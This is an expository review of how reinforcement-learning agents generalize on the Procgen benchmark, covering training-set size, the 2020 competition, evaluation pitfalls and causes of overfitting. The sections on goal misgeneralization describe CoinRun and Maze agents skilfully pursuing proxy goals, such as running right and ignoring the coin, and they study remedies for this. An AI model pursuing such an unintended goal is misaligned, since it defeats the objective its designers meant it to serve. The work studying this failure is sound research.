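For each game, Cobbe's group made training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, trained PPO on each set for 200 million steps, and repeated this four times. In almost every game, agents strongly overfit the small sets. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones.

OpenAI also reported in its announcement that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalize to new ones. Performance on new levels starts to improve noticeably at around 500 training levels, but it may not catch up with performance on the training levels until there are 10,000. In many games, the training score also rose as the set grew, which Cobbe's group again attribute to an implicit curriculum.

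Procgen's standard training set has 500 levels because that number is near the point where generalization begins. A large gap between training and test scores is therefore normal under this protocol, which tests whether a new method can generalize better from too few levels. The number was also fixed to limit computing time. Training on one set size in all sixteen games, four times each at 24 hours per run, takes about 16 × 4 × 24 ≈ 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and the full curves need several set sizes.

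Results differed widely between games. In BossFight, Cobbe and colleagues' graphs show training and test scores within about two points of 10, out of a maximum of 13, for every training set size. Even 100 training levels were enough for fairly good play on new ones. They also warn that with 500 training levels, some games have a small gap between training and test scores only because agents play badly on both sets of levels.

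Keshari recently trained agents on the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. In StarPilot, they earned about 30 points per training level and only about 2 fewer on new levels. In Heist, they got the gem in 69% of the training levels but 30% of the new ones, which is no better than random play. These agents trained without the usual rescaling of rewards, so they may be weaker than standard ones. But Keshari also reads a final test return of about 2 from the easy Heist graph by Cobbe's group, which would mean those agents got the gem in 20% of levels, so the problem is not limited to his agents.

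The two games suggest that agents generalize more easily when they can react to nearby objects than when they have to work out a route through an unfamiliar layout, though two games can't prove it. Seeing the whole layout probably helps, since agents needed at most about 10,000 training levels in Procgen's Maze but about 128,000 in RandomMazes, where they see only the nearby cells. The RandomMazes agents also had a different network, so the view may not account for the whole difference.

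A different kind of policy can begin to generalize from far fewer levels. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) describes an agent with a route planner built into its network. The agent showed signs of generalizing after training on 100 levels in games such as hard Maze. But it learned from expert demonstrations, and its designers chose games that suited the planner.

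### Levels in a fixed order

Many older video games present the same levels in the same order every time. Cobbe's group imitated this in an experiment on the easy setting:

1. The generator produces one sequence of levels, which stays the same throughout training.
2. Every episode begins on the first level of the sequence.
3. If the agent completes a level, it moves on to the next one within the same episode. If it fails, the episode ends and it goes back to the first level.
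4. At test time the rules are the same, but the levels come in a random sequence drawn from the generator.

During training, agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but they did very badly on random sequences of levels. Cobbe's group concluded that the apparent progress in training was an illusion and that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. They think the experiment roughly reproduces how researchers train agents on Atari.

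The result supports the suspicion about Atari scores, but two features of the experiment may exaggerate the drop. The first is that an episode ends at the first failure, so an agent that solves a fraction $q$ of new levels completes an average of $q/(1-q)$ of them per episode. That is nine levels if $q$ is 0.9, two if $q$ is two thirds, and one if $q$ is a half. An agent that completes twenty memorized levels but averages two on a random sequence would look hopeless on a graph, even though it solves two out of three new levels. Cobbe's group plotted the total return per episode rather than the share of levels solved, so readers cannot tell such an agent from one with no skill from the graphs alone.

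The other complication is the number of levels. According to Cobbe's group, agents rarely got past the twentieth. (CoinRun seems to be an exception, since the axis of its graph extends to 1,200 points, which would be about 120 levels at 10 points a coin.) An agent that never gets past level twenty has a training set of twenty levels, and it practises the early ones far more than the late ones. Agents trained on 100 levels had already overfitted strongly, so agents trained on twenty would probably generalize poorly whatever the order. To find out whether the fixed order itself does harm, the group would have had to train other agents on the same twenty levels in random order.

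### Wider networks, and one level at a time

Cobbe's group also compared four networks: Nature-CNN, the standard IMPALA-CNN, and versions of IMPALA-CNN with two and four times as many channels in every layer. Multiplying the channels by $k$ multiplies the weights by roughly $k^2$, because each layer has $k$ times as many filters and each filter has $k$ times as many inputs. The widest network therefore has about sixteen times as many weights as the standard IMPALA-CNN. The group divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, by $\sqrt{k}$ and kept all other settings the same.

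Wider networks did better when trained on unlimited levels, and they also did better on new levels after training on 500. The improvement was fairly consistent, though larger in some games than in others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn, although in the original CoinRun it had solved about 90% of its training levels even when their number was unlimited. Most Procgen games are apparently too varied for such a small network. As in CoinRun, faster learning may explain part of the wider networks' advantage on new levels.

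Cobbe's group also compared PPO with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on unlimited levels. Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings. After the group spread Rainbow's training over eight parallel workers and averaged their updates, it clearly beat PPO in several games, but PPO was much more consistent across the sixteen games.

Besides the large training sets, Cobbe's group trained PPO on just one hard level in each of eight games, and it scored zero on all eight. They offer these levels as tests of exploration, comparable to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an untrained agent rarely finds any reward. An agent can memorize a solution only after finding it at least once, so overfitting is a problem for agents that already succeed in training.

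### The 2020 competition

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a competition on Procgen in 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people from 44 countries registered and that the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions.

Contestants submitted their training code, and the organizers deleted any trained network that came with it. The organizers then ran the code separately for each game, on one graphics processor, for at most two hours and 8 million steps. That is less than a third of the training in the easy protocol. They tested each agent on 1,000 random levels. The contest's staff told a participant on its forum that these would be easy levels.

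Besides the sixteen public games, the organizers built four that contestants couldn't see: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. This prevented teams from tuning their code to the known games alone. The submitted code trained a new agent from scratch on each hidden game too, so the hidden games tested whether the training method carried over to new games, not whether an agent could play a game it had never practised.

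After the early rounds, the ten best teams competed on all twenty games in two tracks. Agents could train on only 200 levels per game in the generalization track and on unlimited levels in the sample-efficiency track. Each team's result was its average normalized score in the best of three trials. The table shows three of the ten teams and the organizers' baseline, which was PPO as Cobbe's group had used it.

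| Team | Algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

TRI, a team from the Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks. Its algorithm extends PPO by training the policy and the value function in partly separate phases.

Both columns are scores on random levels after the same number of steps, so the difference between them is roughly how much the 200-level limit lowered each team's score. Teams could enter different code in each track, which makes the comparison less exact. The baseline lost almost half of its score and TRI about a fifth. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL went from seventh to second, so learning quickly and generalizing from few levels were partly separate skills in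 this contest.

MSRL's result is perhaps the most instructive, because the team didn't change the PPO algorithm. It searched systematically for better settings, altered the size of the network and penalized large weights. Its score on new levels was more than two and a half times the baseline's, so the baseline was evidently far from the best PPO could do in 8 million steps. According to Mohanty and colleagues, almost all the finalists tuned their settings, and most found that it helped a great deal. Several also widened IMPALA-CNN. One contestant, ttom, doubled its channels and averaged the last feature maps before the final layers. Trumpp's group studied a very similar change five years later. Recurrent networks were too slow for the two-hour limit, and showing the agent a few recent frames worked better.

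### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the suite, often on its easy setting, which takes less compute. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) treats the easy setting with 200 training levels as the standard protocol. Agents train on seeds 0 to 199 and then play unlimited levels from seed 200 onwards. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same training levels and tests agents on the full range of easy levels. Scores from the 200-level protocol are not comparable with the 500-level results of Cobbe's group because the levels, the amount of training and the constants in the normalized score are different. In StarPilot, for example, $R_{\max}$ is 64 on the easy setting and 35 on the hard one.

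Other recent work uses the games for purposes that have little to do with new levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels of each game, half easy and half hard, and reports their scores on those same levels. These scores measure how well an algorithm learns, and an agent that memorized the levels could do well. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) uses six of the games to study whether PPO training is stable.

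Procgen is also used to test learning methods developed elsewhere. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a computer search to find a learning rule that could replace human-designed ones such as PPO. A rule found using Atari games also worked on Procgen, which the search had not used. As with the competition's hidden games, the learning rule, rather than an agent's skill at playing, transferred to the new games.

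*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on Procgen, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and robot-control models such as OpenVLA. The models were given recorded play and had to predict the actions. None of them had to learn from random weights what a wall or an enemy looks like, so their results are little evidence of how many levels an agent trained from scratch needs.

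## What the gap measures and what it misses

An agent that plays very well and one that plays very badly can have the same generalization gap. Keshari proposed in September 2026 that researchers distinguish them by reporting the random floor, the score of an agent that acts at random, next to every gap. They would measure it on the same levels and with the same test procedure as the trained agent. Measuring the floor takes minutes and needs no training.

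Keshari trained PPO agents on the easy setting of eight Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game, and tested them on 100 other levels. Most of the agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the standard amount. He trained six agents per game, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. He tested every agent over 384 episodes on each set of levels and measured the floor on the same levels.

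### Equal gaps, unequal agents

The table shows average returns in four of the games after 8 million steps.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | Gap | Random floor on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |

The CoinRun agents had a tiny gap, but they did poorly on old and new levels alike. The coin is worth 10, so their scores mean they solved only 57% of the levels. Random play solved 33%, and a policy that cannot see the screen gets the coin about half the time. The agents had learned little, so their scores had little room to drop on new levels. In the original CoinRun experiments, IMPALA-CNN agents with 100 training levels had a gap of 33 percentage points and still solved 67% of new levels. Ranking by gap would put the weaker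 agents first, although the comparison is rough because the two versions of the game differ.

StarPilot's gap is also indistinguishable from zero, but its agents earned eleven times the random floor. When Keshari trained StarPilot agents for 25 million steps, their return on new levels rose from 18.35 to 27.87, but their return on the training levels rose more, so the gap grew to 2.11. In FruitBot the gap also grew with longer training, from 1.22 to 5.92, but return on new levels fell from 22.89 to 20.96. The gap can therefore grow whether play on new levels improves or worsens, and readers need the separate returns on training and new levels to tell which happened.

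Miner and Heist have practically the same gap. The Miner agents kept most of their skill on new levels, where they earned five times the floor. The Heist agents did no better than random play. Longer training made the contrast in Heist sharper:

| Heist after 25 million steps | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Difference | 3.40 | −0.15 |

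The gap of 3.94 is real, since the agents clearly learned something about their training levels, but they showed no measurable skill on new ones. The 95% interval for the difference between the agents' score and random play's on new levels runs from −0.73 to 0.44. Each Heist level gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the agents may still have a slight advantage over random play, of about four levels in a hundred at most. Random play's scores on the two sets of levels differed by 0.39, which is within measurement error but is a good reason to measure random play on both.

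Researchers often compare methods by their gaps, but this can be misleading, as in the game Heist. After 25 million steps, IMPALA-CNN had a gap of 4.47 and the multi-scale network had a gap of 3.41, a statistically significant difference. On new levels, however, IMPALA-CNN earned about 2.7 and the multi-scale network about 3.3, and neither return was clearly different from the floor of 3.15. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the multi-scale network generalizes better.

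An agent can beat the random floor and still play poorly. In DodgeBall, the agents averaged 1.09 on new levels, significantly above the floor of 0.47 but below the 1.5 scored by a policy that never sees the game. Procgen's normalized scale uses that policy's score as its zero.

### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest

During the test, the experimenter can have the agent sample actions from the policy's probabilities, as PPO does in training, or always take the most likely action, which is often called greedy evaluation. The choice hardly matters if the policy gives one action a probability of 0.98, but if the two leading actions have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.14, always taking the first produces very different behaviour from sampling.

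Keshari tested every agent both ways. The returns below are for the same networks on the same new levels, after 8 million steps.

| Game | Sampled actions | Likeliest action | Random floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| StarPilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, all six agents scored above the floor when they sampled their actions, but below it when they always took the most likely action. FruitBot agents did better when they took the most likely action, so no single correction can convert scores from one method to the other.

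The gap also shrinks when the agents always take the likeliest action, from 1.55 to 0.61 in Miner and from 1.54 to 0.71 in Heist. In Miner, the agents' return on training levels falls from 7.48 to 1.21, about what random play earns in that game, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that they generalize better.

A plausible reason for the collapse is that an agent that always takes its most likely action can repeat a failing move until time runs out, while random variation eventually breaks the loop. Keshari also tested an explanation specific to Procgen, where several of the fifteen actions can have the same effect. In Miner, three actions move the player left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.3, sampling moves the player left 60% of the time, but the most likely single action is "up". Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and picked the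 most probable group. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the returns stayed below the floor, at 0.47 and 0.08. Grouping did not significantly improve on taking the most likely single action in any of the eight games. Duplicates are probably not the main cause, although his grouping was imperfect because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

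Duplicates do distort another common measurement. The entropy of a policy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

describes how widely it spreads its probability. With fifteen actions, $H$ ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$, when all are equally likely. A high value can look like a sign that training has not settled on anything. But a policy that always moves left, and divides its probability equally among three "left" actions, has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ without any doubt about the direction. The Miner policies had an entropy of 2.09, and about two thirds of it was spread over actions with identical effects. Comparing their return with the floor shows that they had learned a good deal, which the raw entropy would not suggest.

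### What researchers' code does

Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including those of Cobbe's and Trumpp's groups, to find out which rule other researchers use. Eleven test agents on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine of the eleven, the sampling comes from a default setting or from code written for training, not from an explicit choice in the test code.

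Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. Sampling tests the policy that PPO trained, and he found no project that used different rules for choosing actions on training and test levels. But someone who re-tests an agent by always taking its most likely action could get a very different gap and attribute the change to something else.

Six of the projects report a running average over test episodes played during training. The agents did not learn from those episodes, but the average combines results from several successive versions of the policy, so it does not exactly describe any one version.

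The choice of test levels can also affect a conclusion. Procgen selects new random levels for each test unless the experimenter fixes a seed. Keshari tested the same Heist agents on three selections and compared the two networks' returns on new levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the networks were really equal, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so whether a test on a single selection found a significant difference could have depended on which levels were drawn.

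Keshari's study is a preprint by a single author, who wrote his final analysis plan after seeing some early results. Six agents per game were too few to settle whether the BigFish and BossFight agents beat the floor. The agents were also weak, with an average normalized score of 0.19 on new levels. This was close to the 0.20 of the PPO baseline in the 2020 competition, which trained for the same number of steps but covered more games. Better-trained policies may concentrate their probability on fewer actions, which would make the choice of rule matter less. In Heist, though, the problem persisted at 25 million steps, when the agents earned 3.00 with sampled actions and 0.92 with the most likely ones. Those longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain every change between 8 and 25 million.

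### The moved coin

All these tests use new levels from the generator that made the training levels, so an agent may have no gap and still fail when the rules or the generator change. Justesen's *Zelda* agents played poorly on human-designed levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a different failure, in which the agent still plays skilfully but heads for the wrong place.

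Langosco's group trained PPO agents with a network based on IMPALA-CNN on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200 million steps. Cobbe's group had needed at most about 10,000 levels to close the gap in a Procgen game, so memorization was unlikely to be a problem. Langosco's group then moved the coin from its usual place by the far-right wall to a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

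In the example of the red and grey rooms, more training rooms would soon have exposed the rule about floor colour. CoinRun's generator, however, always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward on every level it can produce, so both policies have a gap of zero, and even billions of training levels could not distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation. In their conference slides, they give the example of a CoinRun agent that sees its screen with the contrast changed.

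Measuring this failure takes care, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a script that only ran or jumped to the right. Armstrong's group think the small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. They also saw the agent jump endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, which raised the figure to 71.7% after a human chose between two candidate goals, but the standard agent's result does not depend on that method.

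### Right, or to the wall?

An agent that ignores the coin could have learned either of two goals, going right or going to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

PPO's value function predicted the most future reward just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference to that prediction. The policy and the value function share most of one network and learned from the same gameplay, but they responded to different substitutes for the coin.

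Other games produced other substitutes:

- **Maze with fixed cheese:** Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- **Maze with a yellow line:** Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests:** Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys later collected all the keys even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

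The last case differs slightly because collecting keys was useful in training. The agents kept collecting keys when half of them had become worthless.

Calling such behaviour competent pursuit of a wrong goal involves some interpretation, so Langosco's group proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of an episode $\tau$, the record of what an agent did. On the first, the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. On the second, it was following some fixed rule $d$ that links observations to actions, with no goal. Each explanation gives the episode a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

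$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is each candidate's prior weight. An agent meets the definition of goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a 20 × 20 grid, Langosco's group generated paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these were goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route.

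These were artificial paths in a tiny world, and Langosco's group say the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds. For CoinRun, the diagnosis is based on watching what the agents do.

### How much variety corrects the goal

The agents had no evidence that the coin mattered, so an obvious remedy is to provide some. Langosco and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin at a random spot in a fraction of the training levels. When that fraction was 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, the agents ran to the end without getting the coin much less often. Larger fractions helped further. The paper gives the rates only in a graph, but a reader commenting on the experiment's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that randomizing 2% of levels cut the failure rate by a factor of three. The reader also noticed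 that the agents died or got stuck more often as the fraction rose, for reasons nobody has established.

Agents can learn to go to the coin even when it doesn't appear all over the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way also went to coins placed anywhere else. In Maze, Langosco's group gradually enlarged the region around the top right corner where the cheese could appear. Those agents, by contrast, kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

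These results do not establish how rare the informative levels can be before training fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a simple argument that training can fail when such levels are rare. Suppose that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of the separating levels and is optimal on the rest, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, it may stop at the wrong goal whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, ignoring the right goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The argument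 shows only that this failure can happen, and in CoinRun 2% of levels made a large difference.

Abdel Sadek's group then measured the threshold in three simple maze games. Their agents trained with PPO on newly generated levels throughout, so there was no fixed set to memorize. The share of separating levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and all the test levels were separating levels. Agents learned the intended goal only when the share reached about 10% in two of the games, one where the cheese is usually in the corner and one that is a version of keys and chests. About 1% was enough in the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

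They also tried to make better use of rare levels by choosing them according to regret. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. It measures how far the policy falls short of the best that any policy could do on that level. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. If a program keeps a collection of high-regret levels and returns to them repeatedly, the rare informative levels take up a larger share of training. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek's group tried learned the right goal with a share of 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed.

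Nobody normally knows the best possible return on a level, so the group used the highest return the agent had ever achieved there as an estimate. This was unreliable in keys and chests, because an agent seldom gets a high return by luck on levels with few chests, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When a separate algorithm calculated the true maximum, the same method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. If no level separated them, the method had none to select. It could cope with that case only when the program was also able to edit levels to separate the goals, for instance by moving the cheese, and someone still has to build that kind of edit into the program.

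### Which substitute an agent learns

When training leaves the goal ambiguous, the outcome depends on which features the network learns most easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes that changed every episode. They trained twelve agents with PPO to reach one kind of object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second kind. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

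The agents' choices followed a fairly consistent order. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability that an agent picks object A over object B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest, although nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent.

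Shape tended to influence these choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco's group found with the yellow gem and the red line. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks and objects differed, but they suggest that no simple rule such as "colour matters most" will predict what an agent pursues.

The order of training also mattered. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents became more attracted to it and learned much less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

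## Why agents overfit to levels

Many agents come closer to memorizing their training levels than to learning the game, and training return alone doesn't explain why. Researchers have attributed this to misleading scenery, the part of the network that predicts reward, the agent's uncertainty on unfamiliar levels, and how little of each training level the agent explores.

### Scenery that fits the training levels

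Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that rely on details of the image unrelated to how the game works. In *Sonic*, saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. These numbers change as the agent advances, so in a familiar level they predict what comes next well. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the point at which the group stopped training. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character runs forwards.

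If such details cause overfitting, hiding them should improve play on new levels. When Song's group covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10%. Test scores remained far below 5,000, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the test began from various points within the levels.

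In most games, scenery and layout change together from level to level. Song and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks in which only the appearance changes. If $s$ is the true state of the game, such as the positions and speeds of objects, the agent on level $\theta$ observes

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\ g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ renders the state the same way on every level, $g_\theta$ renders it in a way specific to level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two renderings. The rules and rewards don't change between levels, so an agent that used only the output of $f$ would have no generalization gap.

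The simplest of these tasks is a control problem in which the action is a weighted sum of the observed numbers. With a single training level, the agent can read the state from $f$, from $g_\theta$, or from any mixture of the two, and all of these policies produce the same actions in training. On a new level, the part that relies on $g_\theta$ makes the actions wrong. The group proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights never removes this part, so some gap between performance on training and new levels must remain. In experiments with the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

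The group also made an image-based version, in which half of each image came from $f$ and half from $g_\theta$. Nature-CNN generalized worst, IMPALA-CNN better and an enlarged IMPALA-CNN best, the same order as in CoinRun. They then showed networks only the output of $g_\theta$, so that the networks could score well only by memorizing each level. In one such test, Nature-CNN memorized 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN memorized 2 but not 5, and the enlarged IMPALA-CNN could not memorize even 2. Song and colleagues suggest that the structure of the deeper networks discourages this kind of memorization. But the limits must depend heavily on the task, because IMPALA-CNN memorizes a hundred CoinRun levels almost perfectly.

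Misleading scenery can't fully explain overfitting. Zisselman and colleagues trained agents on Maze with the walls and cheese hidden, which left no scenery to mislead them, but the agents still memorized their training mazes. An agent can identify a maze by its layout just as it might by a background, but it can't ignore the layout because it needs to know where the walls are.

### Predicting reward means recognizing the level

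Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one reason why a network picks up irrelevant details. In PPO, the value function and the policy usually share most of one network, and predicting future reward can require information that is useless for choosing an action.

Their example uses two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the goal is always to the right. The levels begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right action at the start is the same in both, to move right. After the first screen the levels differ, and a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black one and 50 to finish the blue one. The goal is worth 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.999, as in the CoinRun experiments, the two starting positions are worth

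$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

Training reduces the squared error of the value function's predictions. If the network treats the two starting screens as the same, its best prediction is 9.64 for both, which leaves some error. It can eliminate that error by associating a black background with 9.76 and a blue one with 9.51. Since the policy uses the same features, it may also come to depend on the background, which provides no useful information on a new level.

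If this explanation is right, a shared network that predicts value very accurately should generalize badly. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones and predicted value less accurately at the end of training. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because extra levels would make values harder to memorize and improve generalization even if the two effects were unrelated.

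Raileanu and Fergus also followed the agents' value predictions through a single Ninja level. The agent trained on 200 levels predicted a value that rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal. It must have had some information about how many steps remained, which they argue it could not have got from the visible part of the level without memorizing. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

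A more direct test is to separate the value function from the policy. But Cobbe's group had found that when each has its own network, agents learn far less even on their training levels, because the reward signal for the policy is sparse and noisy, and value prediction helps the network learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), therefore uses a separate network to predict value and trains the policy network to predict each action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Moving right can have the same advantage at the start of both Ninja levels even though their lengths differ, so predicting advantage depends less on recognizing the level than predicting value does.

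An extended version, IDAAC, also trains a third network to predict, from the policy network's features, which of two moments in an episode came first. The policy network learns features that make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages it from storing how much of a level is left. The table compares these methods with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which won the 2020 competition. Scores are averaged over all sixteen Procgen games on the easy setting with 200 training levels, and scaled so that PPO scores 100 on each set of levels.

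| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC beat PPO by 31% on training levels and by 62% on new ones, so faster learning alone doesn't explain its advantage on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two partial versions of DAAC in four games. In one, the networks were separate but the policy network still predicted value. In the other, a single network predicted both value and advantage. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels. IDAAC's additional benefit is much less certain, since it scored only 1.4 points more than DAAC and scores varied by about 6 points between runs.

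The results for PPG are hard to reconcile with this explanation. PPG trains the policy network to predict value in a separate phase, and Raileanu and Fergus found that its value predictions had much the same trend as those of the PPO agent trained on 200 levels. Yet PPG beat PPO by 52% on new levels. This suggests that a network can learn to predict value on its training levels and still generalize fairly well. The way PPO combines policy and value training may therefore matter more than sharing a network. Raileanu and Fergus also acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

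Researchers are still examining what the policy and value functions need to represent. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 200-level protocol to measure how efficiently the policy's features compress information about the game, and how this changes when the network must also predict other quantities, including the advantage. DAAC has become a standard baseline. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares against it and PPO on eight hard Procgen games.

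### A visible level can still be uncertain

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ask how an agent should act when its limited training means it will misread some new levels. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In its training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on them. Although the map of a new zoo shows where the otters are, the robot has seen too few maps to be sure of reading it correctly. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek.

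As a smaller example, suppose a new level has one exit, on either the left or the right. The screen shows which side, but the agent can't interpret the unfamiliar screen, so to the agent both sides are equally likely. It has five tries, and a wrong try only uses up one of them.

- An agent that makes the same choice every time succeeds in half of such levels.
- An agent that picks a side at random on each try succeeds with probability $1 - (1/2)^5 = 31/32$, or about 97%.
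- An agent that remembers its last try and switches sides always succeeds, in at most two tries.

Training does not favor the random policy or the switching policy, because the agent has learned where the exit is on every training level and does best by going straight there. The three agents perform differently only if they can recover from a mistake. If only one try were allowed, each would succeed half the time.

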